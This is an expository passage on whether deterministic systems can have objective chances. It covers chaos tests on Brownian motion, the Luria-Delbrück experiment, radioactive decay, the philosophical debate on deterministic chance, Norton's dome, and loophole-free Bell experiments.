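Poor resolution can mislead even in one dimension. Cencini and colleagues compare two rules that make a particle wander along a line in much the same way. One is chaotic, and the other is non-chaotic but includes small random kicks. The two are practically indistinguishable at resolutions coarser than the kicks, so the group proposes calling a signal deterministic or stochastic only over a stated range of scales. Gaspard (2015), in *Cycles, randomness, and transport from chaotic dynamics to stochastic processes*, also distinguishes levels of description. In classical mechanics, the molecules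 in a liquid move deterministically, describing the motion of a micrometre-sized particle among them requires a noise term, and the noise is negligible for a particle a centimetre across. This is a useful way to classify models, but it doesn't settle whether the smallest level is deterministic.

### Does Brownian motion come from chaos?

In 1998 Pierre Gaspard and colleagues used ε-entropy to look for chaos among the molecules of a liquid. They followed a 2.5-micrometre particle in water, recording its position every 1/60 of a second to within 25 nanometres. The entropy they calculated from about 150,000 positions, or 42 minutes of motion, rose as 1/ε² and did not level off. They presented this as direct experimental evidence of microscopic chaos.

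The argument relied on the fact that, in a deterministic system, the ε-entropy at any resolution cannot exceed the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. A positive ε-entropy therefore means that at least one exponent is positive and the system is chaotic. Cencini and colleagues identify two weaknesses. First, Gaspard's team assumed determinism from the start, although noise gives the same 1/ε² pattern. Second, they neglected the limits of the data. The inequality applies only to the true entropy, but an entropy calculated from short words is usually too high, and can be well above zero even when the true value is zero.

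Critics then produced the same pattern without chaos. In *Microscopic chaos from Brownian motion?*, Dettmann, Cohen and van Beijeren simulated a point particle moving among fixed squares scattered at random on a plane. All the squares have the same orientation, so the particle moves in only four directions. Two nearby paths can split at a corner, but bouncing off flat sides never separates them exponentially. Gaspard's method, applied to a million positions of this particle, gave practically the same results as for the particle in water.

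They attributed this to the time between measurements. Molecules in a liquid collide about every 10⁻¹² seconds, so some ten billion collision times pass between recorded positions. Ruling out a non-chaotic explanation would require the particle to return so close to an earlier path that it stayed close until the next measurement. They estimated that this would take at least 10³⁴ recorded positions and about 10²⁴ years.

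Grassberger and Schreiber, in *Does macroscopic disorder imply microscopic chaos?*, give a more physical example. In an ideal gas, whose molecules never collide with each other, a suspended particle still performs Brownian motion. Each molecule arrives from far away, strikes the particle once and leaves. The motion is irregular because the molecules started with unrelated positions and speeds, and nothing has to amplify small differences. They also point out that in an infinitely large system, whether nearby states separate exponentially can depend on the choice of distance measure.

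Cecconi and colleagues add up 10,000 regular oscillations, a sum much like the random force in Zwanzig's model, and compare it with a random walk. With 100,000 points from each, neither the graphs nor the entropies distinguish the two. Cencini and colleagues list five kinds of system that can produce the 1/ε² pattern.

| System | Source of the irregular motion |
|---|---|
| Particle following a chaotic rule | Chaos |
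| Particle following a non-chaotic rule with random kicks | Noise |
| Random walk | Noise |
| Sum of many regular oscillations | Unrelated starting phases |
| Particle among scattered squares | Position of the squares |

In *Deterministic Brownian Motion*, Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska replace the noise with a deterministic source. They kick a particle at regular intervals, using a simple chaotic rule to set the strength of each kick, and the particle moves like a Brownian particle.

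The 1998 experiment measured diffusion precisely, but diffusion does not show whether the molecules move chaotically. Dettmann and Cohen, in *Microscopic chaos and diffusion*, consider Brownian motion most likely chaotic and object only to the supposed proof. They also found that they could tell their chaotic and non-chaotic simulations apart by looking for stretches where the particle almost repeats the same loop several times. Such stretches are unlikely in a chaotic system because small differences soon carry the particle off the loop. However, their simulations sampled the motion about once per collision, which nobody could do for a particle in water. In a later paper on the experiment, Briggs, Sengers, Gaspard and colleagues (2001) described the positive entropy only as "consistent with microscopic chaos".

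### Luria and Delbrück's bacteria

A well-designed experiment can reveal a mechanism even when we cannot predict individual outcomes. When a virus attacks a large population of bacteria, a few usually survive, and their descendants are resistant. In 1943 the biologist Salvador Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück asked whether contact with the virus made the survivors resistant, or whether they had already mutated while the population was growing.

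Both explanations can give the same average number of survivors, but they predict different amounts of variation between cultures. If contact with the virus gives each bacterium the same small chance of becoming resistant, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If mutations happen during growth, the number of survivors depends on when they occur. A bacterium that mutates in the last generation leaves one or two resistant cells, while one that mutates ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should therefore have few or no survivors, and an occasional one should have a great many.

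In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 20 small cultures separately and exposed each to the virus. Eleven had no resistant bacteria, but the others included counts of 35, 64 and 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance about 750. To check that this variation did not come from the counting method, they took ten samples from a single large culture. Those had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of about 18, as expected from a Poisson distribution.

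The result strongly supports mutation before exposure. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11, a culture has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of having no resistant bacteria, yet more than half of the cultures had none. Separate cultures were essential to the test because samples from the single large culture would have looked much the same under either explanation.

The experiment does not rule out mutations after exposure in other situations, because the virus killed sensitive bacteria quickly and left them little time to mutate. Bacteria starved of usable food do not die at once, and in 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported that such bacteria acquired some useful mutations after the starvation began. Biologists argued for years about why. The variation between cultures shows when the mutations happened, but not whether they were fundamentally random, since an undetected molecular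 cause for each one would produce the same counts.

### Radioactive atoms that do not age

For a radioactive nucleus, the simplest mechanism to look for is ageing. If k is the probability of decay per unit of time, a nucleus survives for a time t with probability e^(−kt). The probability that a nucleus which has already survived for a time s will survive for a further time t is

e^(−k(s + t)) / e^(−ks) = e^(−kt).

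The age of a radioactive nucleus doesn't affect its chance of decaying in the coming year, whereas older light bulbs are more likely to fail and older people are more likely to die. If something inside a nucleus gradually wore out, an old sample would decay faster than the exponential decay formula predicts.

In 1988 Eric Norman and colleagues measured the decay of manganese-56, which has a half-life of about 2.6 hours, for 45 half-lives, after which only about one nucleus in 35 trillion remains. They found no departure from the exponential formula. Quantum theory predicts slight departures at extremely short and long times, but they are far too small to matter in ordinary measurements.

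A constant rate also rules out a mixture of nuclei with different rates. Suppose half of the nuclei in a sample had a probability of 0.2 of decaying in an hour and the other half 0.8, like the isotopes in the sealed box. Half of the sample would decay in the first hour. The slow-decaying nuclei would then make up 80% of the survivors, so only 32% of the survivors would decay in the second hour.

Decay times alone cannot rule out other hidden mechanisms. Each nucleus might acquire a fixed lifetime when it forms, and if those lifetimes followed the exponential formula, the sample would decay at a constant rate. Or each nucleus might contain a chaotic variable, like x in the logistic map, and decay when that variable entered a very small range.

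Experimenters can also check whether something outside the nucleus affects its decay rate. In 2008 Jere Jenkins, Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues pointed out annual variations of roughly 0.1% in long records from laboratories in the United States and Germany. The rates seemed to follow the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the researchers suggested that neutrinos or some other solar influence might be responsible. But temperature and humidity also change with the seasons and can affect detectors, so the records could not show whether the nuclei or the equipment had changed.

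Later measurements provided strong evidence against the claim that radioactive decay rates vary with distance from the Sun. The physicist Peter Cooper found no such variation in the plutonium power source of the Cassini spacecraft, whose distance from the Sun changed far more than the Earth's does. In 2016 Stefaan Pommé and colleagues compared measurements from 14 laboratories, covering periods from 200 days to four decades. The deviations differed from one laboratory to another, as would be expected if equipment faults caused them. Measurements from the most stable instruments set upper limits of 0.0006% to 0.008% on any annual variation.

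Some external conditions affect decay rates. Beryllium-7 decays by absorbing one of its own electrons, and its half-life changes by around 1% when its chemical surroundings change. Knowing those surroundings improves the estimate of k but still doesn't make it possible to predict when a particular atom will decay.

### A procedure for looking

A search for a hidden mechanism should combine several kinds of test.

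1. Vary the conditions, and restart the system from states as nearly alike as possible, as Diaconis's machine did with coins. If restarting is impossible, running many separate copies may help, as it did with the bacteria.

2. Measure candidate causes and check whether the probabilities change with them. It is better to set a cause deliberately than to wait for it to vary, because something else, such as the temperature of a detector, may vary at the same time. Allow for the number of causes tried: out of 100 irrelevant ones, about five will pass a test that chance alone passes 5% of the time.

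3. Sharpen the resolution in both value and time, and see whether the predictions improve. Readings should be closer together than the time the system takes to lose the effects of its earlier state. For a particle that undergoes billions of collisions between readings, a failure to improve would mean little.

4. Try to predict outcomes that played no part in building the model, starting with the next few. An advantage in predicting new outcomes, like the one gamblers have gained at roulette by timing the ball, shows that the measurements contain relevant information even if the explanation for it is wrong.

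5. If every attempt fails, state what the failure excludes. Someone who predicts 500 of 1,000 fair-looking tosses correctly has good evidence that this method is not right more than about 53% of the time. That says little about other methods or about measurements nobody has made, and the letters from the logistic map would defeat every method that used the letters alone. Excluding a whole class of mechanisms requires a theory of what all its members would have in common, as in the tests that use entangled particles.

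## Deciding whether a deterministic system can have objective chances

Suppose a judge knows that a roulette wheel is deterministic and that red comes up very close to half the time whoever spins it. The probability of red is not fundamental, because the complete state λ settles the colour. But something about the wheel or the laws of nature may still make 1/2 the right value for anyone who has not measured the spin. *Compatibilists* hold that such a value can be an objective chance even in a deterministic world, while *incompatibilists* hold that it can only express ignorance.

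### The Principal Principle

Both sides mostly accept a rule connecting chance with belief. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, named it the Principal Principle because it seemed to capture all we know about chance. Let X be the statement that A has a chance of x at a certain time, and let E be the rest of a person's evidence. A reasonable person's credences should then satisfy

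C(A | X and E) = x,

provided that E is *admissible*. Evidence is admissible if it affects the person's credence in A only by affecting what they believe about the chance of A.

Lewis imagines someone who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, and who then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If they are still sure of the chance, their credence in heads should stay at 50%, because earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads at noon is inadmissible evidence, and it should raise their credence almost to 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. If their credence is 27% that the chance is 50%, 22% that it is 35% and 51% that it is 80%, their credence in heads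 should be 62%.

Lewis thought real coin tosses involve chance, partly because air resistance depends on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. He later wrote that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done".

### Why determinism seems to leave only 0 and 1

Schaffer's *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) is the fullest defence of Lewis's conclusion. In the central argument, Schaffer supposes that a deterministic coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads and derives a contradiction.

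1. Just before the toss, the whole history of the world up to that moment is admissible evidence, and so are the laws of nature.
2. In a deterministic world, the history and the laws together entail either that the coin will land heads or that it will not.
3. A reasonable person who knew them would therefore have a credence of 1 or 0 in heads.
4. The Principal Principle requires the same person to have a credence of 1/2.

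Schaffer adds two shorter arguments. The first is that tails can have some chance only if it is possible given the past and the laws, but determinism allows only one future. The second is that chances must follow from the past and the laws, which in a deterministic world yield only the outcome itself.

The first step of the main argument is open to doubt. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* points out that Lewis's theory rules out deterministic chance only with additional assumptions. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, rejects the assumption about admissibility. If the history and laws entail heads, they bear on heads as directly as the witness's report does, so they are inadmissible by Lewis's definition. The Principal Principle then does not apply to a person who knows them, and the contradiction disappears.

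Hoefer also denies that the chance of an outcome changes once it has happened. If someone tossed a fair coin yesterday and offers a bet on it today, a person who has not heard the result should still have a credence of 1/2. Lewis would say the chance is now 0 or 1, whereas Hoefer says it is still 1/2.

Hoefer's reply defeats the argument from credence, but it makes the Principal Principle less useful for identifying chances. If all information better than the supposed chance is inadmissible, a probability that merely suits people with limited evidence may satisfy the principle too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* describes a related result in which some probability functions obey the principle perfectly but are so unlike chances that nobody would accept them as chances. Compatibilists therefore have to explain what else makes a number a chance.

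### Chances at a coarser level

One answer is that an event can have different chances at different levels of description. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, gives the example of crossing two pea plants that each carry genes for both round and wrinkled peas, and for both yellow and green. Round and yellow are dominant, so by Mendel's laws an offspring has a chance of 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.1875, of having round green peas. If physics is deterministic, the exact state of the molecules gives the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both values, each at its own level. We already accept that chances change over time. Someone walking through a maze may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre when they enter and a 26% chance half an hour later. Glynn thinks chance depends on the level of description as well as the time.

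Schaffer's principles then need a small change. A higher-level chance must follow from the history and the laws *of that level*, and the event must be possible given those laws. Glynn defends the change by imagining a world where the fundamental laws leave only an astronomically small quantum chance that a certain plant will not have round green peas. Mendel's laws still give a chance of 0.8125 that it will not, and Schaffer's original principle allows this because the outcome is possible. If the tiny quantum possibility were removed, the principle would require the Mendelian chance to fall from 0.8125 to 0, although nothing relevant to breeding would have changed.

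Glynn also argues that causes usually raise the chances of their effects, which they could not do if every chance were 0 or 1. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* observes that an incompatibilist can accept that roundabouts make accidents less likely, but may have to describe this as a reduction in the "epistemic probability" of accidents. This sounds odd, since towns build roundabouts to prevent accidents, not to change anyone's expectations. An incompatibilist could reply that roundabouts reduce the number of accidents, which is a fact about frequencies.

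In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) define a higher-level state mathematically as a group of lower-level states treated as one, which is a form of coarse-graining. Two deterministic histories can pass through the same groups for a while and then separate, so the higher-level past does not determine the higher-level future. In their example, a number s between 0 and 1 becomes 2s if it is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2s otherwise. We observe only whether s is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). Starting from 1/7, the numbers are 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the letters are AABBAB. As with the logistic map, either letter can follow any record. Each record of n letters comes from an interval of starting values, and these intervals all have the same length, so it seems natural to give each letter a chance of 1/2.

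List and Pivato then test for ignorance separately at each level. A probability is purely epistemic if complete knowledge of the past, described at that level, would turn it into 0 or 1. Before two dice are thrown, the 1/36 probability of a pair of ones counts as a chance. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, it is epistemic. Likewise, the risk of theft at a railway station next week may be a chance for the police, but the probability that a certain suspect committed last year's murder is not.

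This distinction is useful, but incompatibilists can question whether it identifies chances. List and Pivato consider it a category mistake to use a lower-level state to calculate the chance of a higher-level event. Yet gamblers can gain an advantage at roulette by timing the ball. They could answer that the gamblers have moved to a finer level, and that in List and Pivato's own example some chance remains however finely we divide the interval into a finite number of parts. But the chance varies with the level, and nothing about the system singles out one level. Glynn concedes that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history should plausibly follow the fundamental chance of 0 or 1. In *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, Kinney (2021) argues that the case for emergent chance depends on one way of relating coarse events to fine ones, and proposes another.

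The branching also doesn't explain the value of the chance. List and Pivato acknowledge that many other chances would fit the same set of possible records. For example, A could be nine times as probable as B at every step. A chance of 1/2 seems natural because it gives both letters the same probability and matches the lengths of the intervals, but using lengths as probabilities assumes that the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere.

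### Chances from the dynamics

Perhaps a deterministic system's motion determines the probabilities of its outcomes. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (Bonds, Burson and colleagues, 2024) names Abrams, Strevens, Rosenthal and Hoefer as philosophers who think the method of arbitrary functions gives objective probabilities a physical foundation. For a roulette wheel, the method derives nearly equal odds for red and black from any smooth enough distribution of spin speeds, but its supporters disagree about what justifies assuming a smooth distribution.

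Michael Strevens bases the odds on how the starting conditions of actual spins vary, and how they would vary in similar circumstances. Marshall Abrams also relies on frequencies, taken from large collections of starting conditions that occur in nature. Using frequencies ties the odds to facts about the world, but it raises a problem that frequentists also face, since even a long series of spins could happen to have an unrepresentative spread of starting conditions. Jacob Rosenthal avoids frequencies by using the share of possible starting states that lead to red, but this share depends on how we measure the size of a range of states.

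Wayne Myrvold's *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) puts these odds in a middle category called *epistemic chances*. People begin with different credences about the starting state, and the dynamics turns those credences into nearly the same credence about the outcome.

We can calculate this for the doubling rule behind the logistic map, which doubles θ (a number between 0 and 1) and drops any whole-number part. Suppose Ann thinks high starting values are more likely, with a density of 2θ, and Ben thinks low ones are, with a density of 2(1 − θ). Their credences that θ is above 1/2 at the start are 0.75 and 0.25. After n doublings these become

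1/2 + 1/(4 × 2ⁿ) and 1/2 − 1/(4 × 2ⁿ).

After ten doublings they are about 0.5002 and 0.4998. Ann and Ben still disagree about where θ started, but they nearly agree about where it is now.

The agreement depends on physics as well as on opinion, but not every possible credence leads to it. Someone certain that θ started at exactly 1/3 will expect it to alternate between 1/3 and 2/3, and will have credence 0 that it is above 1/2 after ten doublings. Myrvold need only consider reasonable credences, and people with ordinary instruments could not reasonably be so certain. That limit concerns what people can know, so the word "epistemic" is apt.

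Chloé de Canson, in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, distinguishes three senses in which a probability might be objective, and argues that the method does not show that dynamics makes probabilities objective in any of them. Laws of motion can turn one probability distribution into another, but they cannot produce a distribution where there was none. They also apply to irregular distributions just as well as to smooth ones, so excluding the irregular ones requires a reason from outside the dynamics. These points are a serious objection to deriving objective chances from mechanics alone. They are a weaker objection to Myrvold, who openly starts from credences.

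Explaining the spread of starting states by earlier events doesn't help much. A croupier's spins may vary smoothly because the croupier's muscles and nerves do, but we can then ask why those vary smoothly. If we keep going, we eventually need a probability distribution for the beginning of the universe.

### Making the starting distribution a law

Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of many particles, sometimes uses such a distribution. Glynn describes a version by the philosopher David Albert that has three postulates:

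- The particles obey Newton's deterministic laws of motion.
- The universe began in a state of very low entropy (the *Past Hypothesis*).
- Every detailed state compatible with that beginning is equally probable, in the sense of a uniform distribution.

Entropy here measures how many detailed states fit a coarse description. The Past Hypothesis is necessary because Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. If we treated every detailed state that fits the coarse description of a glass of half-melted ice as equally probable, we would correctly predict that the ice will have melted further in ten minutes. But we would also wrongly infer that it was more melted ten minutes ago. The Past Hypothesis rules out that history by assuming a low-entropy beginning.

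The philosopher Barry Loewer uses Lewis's account of laws to argue that all three postulates are laws. In this account, the *best system* is the summary of everything that happens in the world that best balances simplicity, strength (how informative it is) and fit (how probable it makes the actual course of events). The laws are the regularities in the best system, and the chances are the probabilities given by its probabilistic laws. One simple distribution adds a great deal of information about melting ice, spreading smoke and tossed coins. Loewer concludes that this distribution belongs in the best system and that a deterministic world can therefore have chances.

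Schaffer objects that adding the exact initial state of the universe to the laws of motion would be far more informative, because the two together entail every detail of history. Glynn replies that they still do not give a general account of what happens when someone crosses two pea plants of a certain kind, since "pea plant" covers countless arrangements of particles. The exact state might also be extremely complicated to specify. Hoefer notes that Lewis's account leaves open whether the state counts as one additional proposition or infinitely many. The dispute therefore depends on a standard of simplicity that nobody has made precise.

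Hoefer agrees with Lewis that chances depend on the overall pattern of events, but not that they depend on the fundamental laws. On Lewis's account, we might need to finish physics before we knew whether lotteries involve chance. Hoefer considers this disastrous, because lotteries and card games plainly involve objective probabilities, and catching the 9:37 train to work may too.

If chances depend on the pattern of events, they can conflict with the Principal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin that has a 1/2 chance of heads because it has landed heads in about half of its tosses. The coin then has a tiny positive chance of landing heads a million times in a row. If that happened, the pattern would be different and the chance would not be 1/2. Under the principle, we should give this run some credence if we assume the chance is 1/2, even though that assumption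 rules the run out. Lewis and others changed the principle so that credence should match the chance *given the evidence*. This makes almost no difference to ordinary predictions.

Explanation is a harder problem for this view, because if a chance merely summarises events, it is difficult to see how it could help to bring them about. Philosophers who believe that laws govern events cannot simply adopt Loewer's answer, and *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes deterministic chance as an open problem for them. According to the same paper, Bohm's deterministic version of quantum theory also needs a starting distribution. The paper proposes a law that specifies a single quantum state for the beginning of the universe, from which a uniform distribution follows mathematically. This removes the separate probability postulate but makes the starting state a law.

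### Why ice melts

Albert argues that the probabilities of statistical mechanics cannot just express ignorance. An ice cube in a warm room would melt no matter what anyone knew about its molecules, even if nobody existed. If the probabilities explain the melting but describe only our ignorance, then our ignorance seems to help melt the ice, which is absurd.

An ignorance theorist can answer that the molecules and the laws of motion explain the melting, while our limited knowledge explains why we expected it. Bricmont takes this approach, treating facts and laws as objective and probabilities as a form of reasoning about them. On this view, a probabilistic explanation shows that someone with the available information would have predicted the result. Heat can therefore flow objectively from hot to cold even if probabilities are not objective features of the world.

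This answers the charge that ignorance melts ice, but it does not fully explain why ice cubes with very different arrangements of molecules all melt. The missing fact is that nearly all the arrangements compatible with ice in a warm room lead to melting. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, calls behaviour *typical* if almost all starting states lead to it. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann related the entropy S of a coarse state to the size W of the region of detailed states that it covers:

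S = k_B ln W.

Melting one gram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334 joules of heat. If the heat comes from a room at 20 °C, the water's entropy rises by 334/273, or 1.22 joules per kelvin, and the room's falls by 334/293, or 1.14, so the total rises by about 0.083. Dividing by k_B gives 6 × 10²¹, so the region for the melted gram is about e^(6 × 10²¹) times as large as the region for the frozen one. The molecules would need a very special arrangement to avoid moving into the larger region, though its size alone does not prove that they will.

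"Almost all" still requires a way to measure the size of a region. Hubert says that the same things are typical on any measure that gives size zero to every region that has size zero on the standard measure. This claim is too strong for a real glass of water. The exceptional arrangements fill a tiny region, but its size is not zero, so a distribution concentrated there would satisfy Hubert's condition and make melting very unlikely. But a distribution could favour those arrangements by a factor of a trillion trillion and melting would still be practically certain. So the conclusion that ice melts depends much less on the starting distribution than a precise probability of 1/2 would.

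On the standard measure, few arrangements are exceptional, and this is a fact about physics that does not depend on what anyone knows. To turn it into a probability, we must also assume that the actual arrangement is not exceptional. In *Deterministic probability*, Lyon (2011) places the probabilities of statistical mechanics in a third category, *counterfactual probability*, which is neither chance nor credence and conveys information about what would have happened in other circumstances. This fits the ice example well, because the ice would have melted from almost any other starting arrangement of its molecules.

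### Norton's dome

A theory can also be indeterministic without giving any probabilities. The philosopher John Norton described a dome on which a ball can rest at the very top. The surface has no friction, and its height falls as the distance r from the top, measured along the surface, raised to the power 3/2. In suitable units, Newton's second law for the ball is

d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is r = 0 at all times, so the ball never moves. But the ball can also stay at rest until any time T and then slide off, with

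r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. At time T itself the ball has no velocity and no net force acts on it, so the motion breaks none of Newton's laws. This is easier to accept in reverse. A ball slid up the dome at exactly the right speed comes to rest at the top after a finite time, and Newton's laws allow any such motion to run backwards. On an ordinary rounded hill the ball would take forever to reach the top.

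Newton's laws do not determine when the ball will start to move or how probable each time is. The symmetry of the dome might suggest that all directions are equally probable, but we cannot treat all future seconds as equally probable, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. An exponential formula like the one for radioactive decay would need a rate, which the laws do not provide. P(outcome | λ) therefore has no value, so the λ test gives no result.

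Some philosophers object that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system, since its curvature is infinite at the top. It also cannot be built from atoms. These objections matter to whether real balls behave this way, but less to the logical point that a theory can allow several futures without assigning chances to them.

### Del Santo and Gisin's unfinished numbers

The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin question whether even classical systems are deterministic. In *Physics without determinism* (2019), they point out that the usual deterministic reading gives every position and speed a value with infinitely many digits. They argue that a finite region of space cannot contain infinite information, and propose that only some of the digits are definite at any time, with more becoming definite as time passes. Each later binary digit has a *propensity*, an objective tendency to be 0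 or 1, and far enough along the number the two propensities are equal.

Under the doubling rule, whether θ is above 1/2 after 100 steps depends on the 101st binary digit of its starting value. In the usual interpretation, that digit exists from the start, so a probability of 1/2 expresses ignorance. In Del Santo and Gisin's interpretation, the digit may not be settled yet, in which case the probability is fundamental. Both interpretations use the same rule, but λ is different.

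Measurements cannot decide between the two interpretations, because nobody can measure enough digits to tell whether the rest already exist. The case for indeterminism therefore depends on the premise about information, which is debatable because a rod might have an exact length without anything in it storing the digits. Del Santo and Gisin also need to explain when and how a digit becomes definite, which the usual interpretation does not. Still, someone who calls a coin deterministic because it obeys Newton's equations is also assuming that its starting position and speed have exact values.

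## Testing whether quantum outcomes were fixed in advance

Physicists cannot tell from decay times alone whether something inside each atom fixed the moment of its decay. But they can test a large class of hidden mechanisms at once by measuring pairs of particles, because every mechanism in the class limits how strongly the two results can be correlated.

### Entangled pairs and hidden instructions

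A *qubit* is a quantum system that gives one of two results when measured, written +1 and −1. The spin of an electron and the polarization of a photon are examples. The experimenter chooses a direction, called the *setting*, for each measurement. Two qubits are *entangled* if quantum theory describes them by a joint state that does not reduce to a separate state for each. In one entangled state, the *singlet*, each qubit gives +1 half the time whatever the setting, but two measurements along the same direction always give opposite results, even if the qubits are kilometres apart.

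Ordinary objects can be correlated at a distance too. If someone posts the two gloves of a pair to different cities, whoever opens one parcel knows at once which glove is in the other. No signal passes between the cities, because each glove was left-handed or right-handed all along. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued for a similar account of entangled particles. *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (Colbeck and Renner, 2013) recounts their reasoning that if we can predict a distant result with certainty, a complete theory should contain something that represents its value. Quantum theory contains nothing of the kind, so they concluded that it was incomplete. The part of the complete state λ that it leaves out would be a *hidden variable*.

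The question of whether deterministic hidden variables were possible came up again in a debate in *Nature* in the mid-1940s. Erwin Schrödinger drafted a reply with an explicit hidden-variable model, but it remained unpublished until Del Santo (2026) transcribed it in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate*. Del Santo considers the model a proof that deterministic hidden variables were possible, not a sign that Schrödinger believed in determinism.

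For one qubit and one setting, a result fixed in advance can match the predictions of quantum theory. If quantum theory gives +1 a probability p, let λ be a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the result be +1 whenever λ is less than p. This rule is deterministic and gives the right frequencies. Difficulties arise only for pairs of qubits, when two people far apart choose their settings separately.

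### The CHSH inequality

The physicist John Bell discovered the difficulty in 1964. Five years later John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived the CHSH inequality, the version that many experiments now use.

Alice and Bob each receive one qubit from every pair, and each chooses setting 0 or setting 1. Suppose λ contains an instruction for every setting. Alice's result is a₀ if she chooses 0 and a₁ if she chooses 1, and Bob's is b₀ or b₁. All four numbers are +1 or −1. Now consider

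a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2, and if they differ, the reverse is true. The expression is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair. They estimate the average of a₀b₀ from the pairs for which both chose 0, and the other averages in the same way. If their choices have nothing to do with λ, each group is a fair sample of all the pairs, so

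S = ⟨a₀b₀⟩ + ⟨a₀b₁⟩ + ⟨a₁b₀⟩ − ⟨a₁b₁⟩ ≤ 2.

We can also count a trial as a success if the two results differ when both settings are 1 and match otherwise. No set of instructions can succeed for all four combinations of settings. The best ones succeed for three, so if Alice and Bob choose their settings at random, at most 75% of trials succeed. In general, the proportion of successes is 1/2 + S/8.

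S still cannot exceed 2 if the instructions involve chance. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, stress that the argument does not assume determinism. The state λ may give only a probability for each result, provided that Alice's probabilities do not depend on Bob's setting or result, and vice versa. The four numbers are then averages between −1 and +1. For each λ, S is at most |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|, which equals twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁| and is therefore at most 2.

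Quantum theory predicts a larger value. For two spins in the singlet state, the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the settings. If Alice measures at 0° or 90° and Bob at 225° or 135°, the angle is 45° when both choose their second setting and 135° otherwise. Three of the averages are 1/√2 and the fourth is −1/√2, so S = 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83. This is the highest value that quantum theory allows, and at this value 85% of trials hit the target. Alice and Bob cannot use the correlation to send messages, since each still gets +1 half the time whatever the other does.

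### Loophole-free experiments

Experiments have found violations of Bell's inequalities since the 1970s, but the early experiments relied on extra assumptions that left *loopholes*, or ways that local hidden variables could have produced the same results.

The *locality loophole* is open if a signal could carry Alice's setting to Bob's side before his measurement ends. Experimenters close it by placing the two sides far apart and measuring so quickly that even light could not travel between them in time.

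The *fair-sampling loophole* is open if the experiment fails to detect many particles. Suppose half the pairs carry instructions that miss the target only if both settings are 1, and the other half carry instructions that miss only if both are 0. Alice's detector could fail to respond to particles from the first group when she chooses 1, and to particles from the second group when she chooses 0. It would then detect only half of its particles, but every trial in which both detectors responded would hit the target, and S would appear to be 4. Experimenters close this loophole by counting every trial, which requires efficient detectors.

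The *memory loophole* arises if the devices can adapt to earlier trials. Experimenters close it by using statistics that do not treat the trials as independent.

In 2015 three groups each closed all these loopholes in a single experiment, and other groups have since done the same. In the table, P is an upper limit on the probability that local hidden variables would produce a violation at least as strong by chance.

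| Experiment | System | Separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | Electron spins in diamond | 1.3 km | S = 2.42 ± 0.20, P = 0.04 |
| Vienna, 2015 | Photons | 58 m | P below 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | Photons | 185 m | P about 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Munich, 2017 | Rubidium atoms | 398 m | S = 2.22 ± 0.03, P below 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Zurich, 2023 | Superconducting circuits | 30 m | S = 2.075 ± 0.003, P below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

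The Delft result is the least certain because it came from only 245 trials. Each spin emitted a photon, and a station between the spins signalled when the photons had entangled them. This happened about once an hour. No trial was lost, because a trial began only after this signal. The Vienna and Boulder groups tested a related inequality, so their results are not usually given as values of S.

*Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (Storz, Schär and colleagues, 2023) describes the Zurich experiment. Two circuits sat in refrigerators at about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero, and a cooled aluminium tube joined them so that a microwave photon could entangle them. In each trial, it took 17 nanoseconds to generate a random setting, 14 to send it to the circuit, 12 to rotate the qubit, 50 to read it and 14 to carry the signal out. The total, 107 nanoseconds, is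 just under the 110 or so that light needs to cover the 33 metres from one side's random number generator to the other side's recorder. The group ran just over a million such trials in about 20 minutes.

S was well below 2.83 mainly because the entanglement was imperfect. According to a formula that Storz and colleagues give, the quality of their entangled state and measurements limited S to about 2.09. S was still more than 22 standard errors above 2. P was small because the experiment had many trials. The strength of the correlation is measured by S, which was larger in Delft.

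### Three assumptions and the cost of giving them up

At least one assumption behind the inequality must be false. Physicists disagree about which, because each has a cost.

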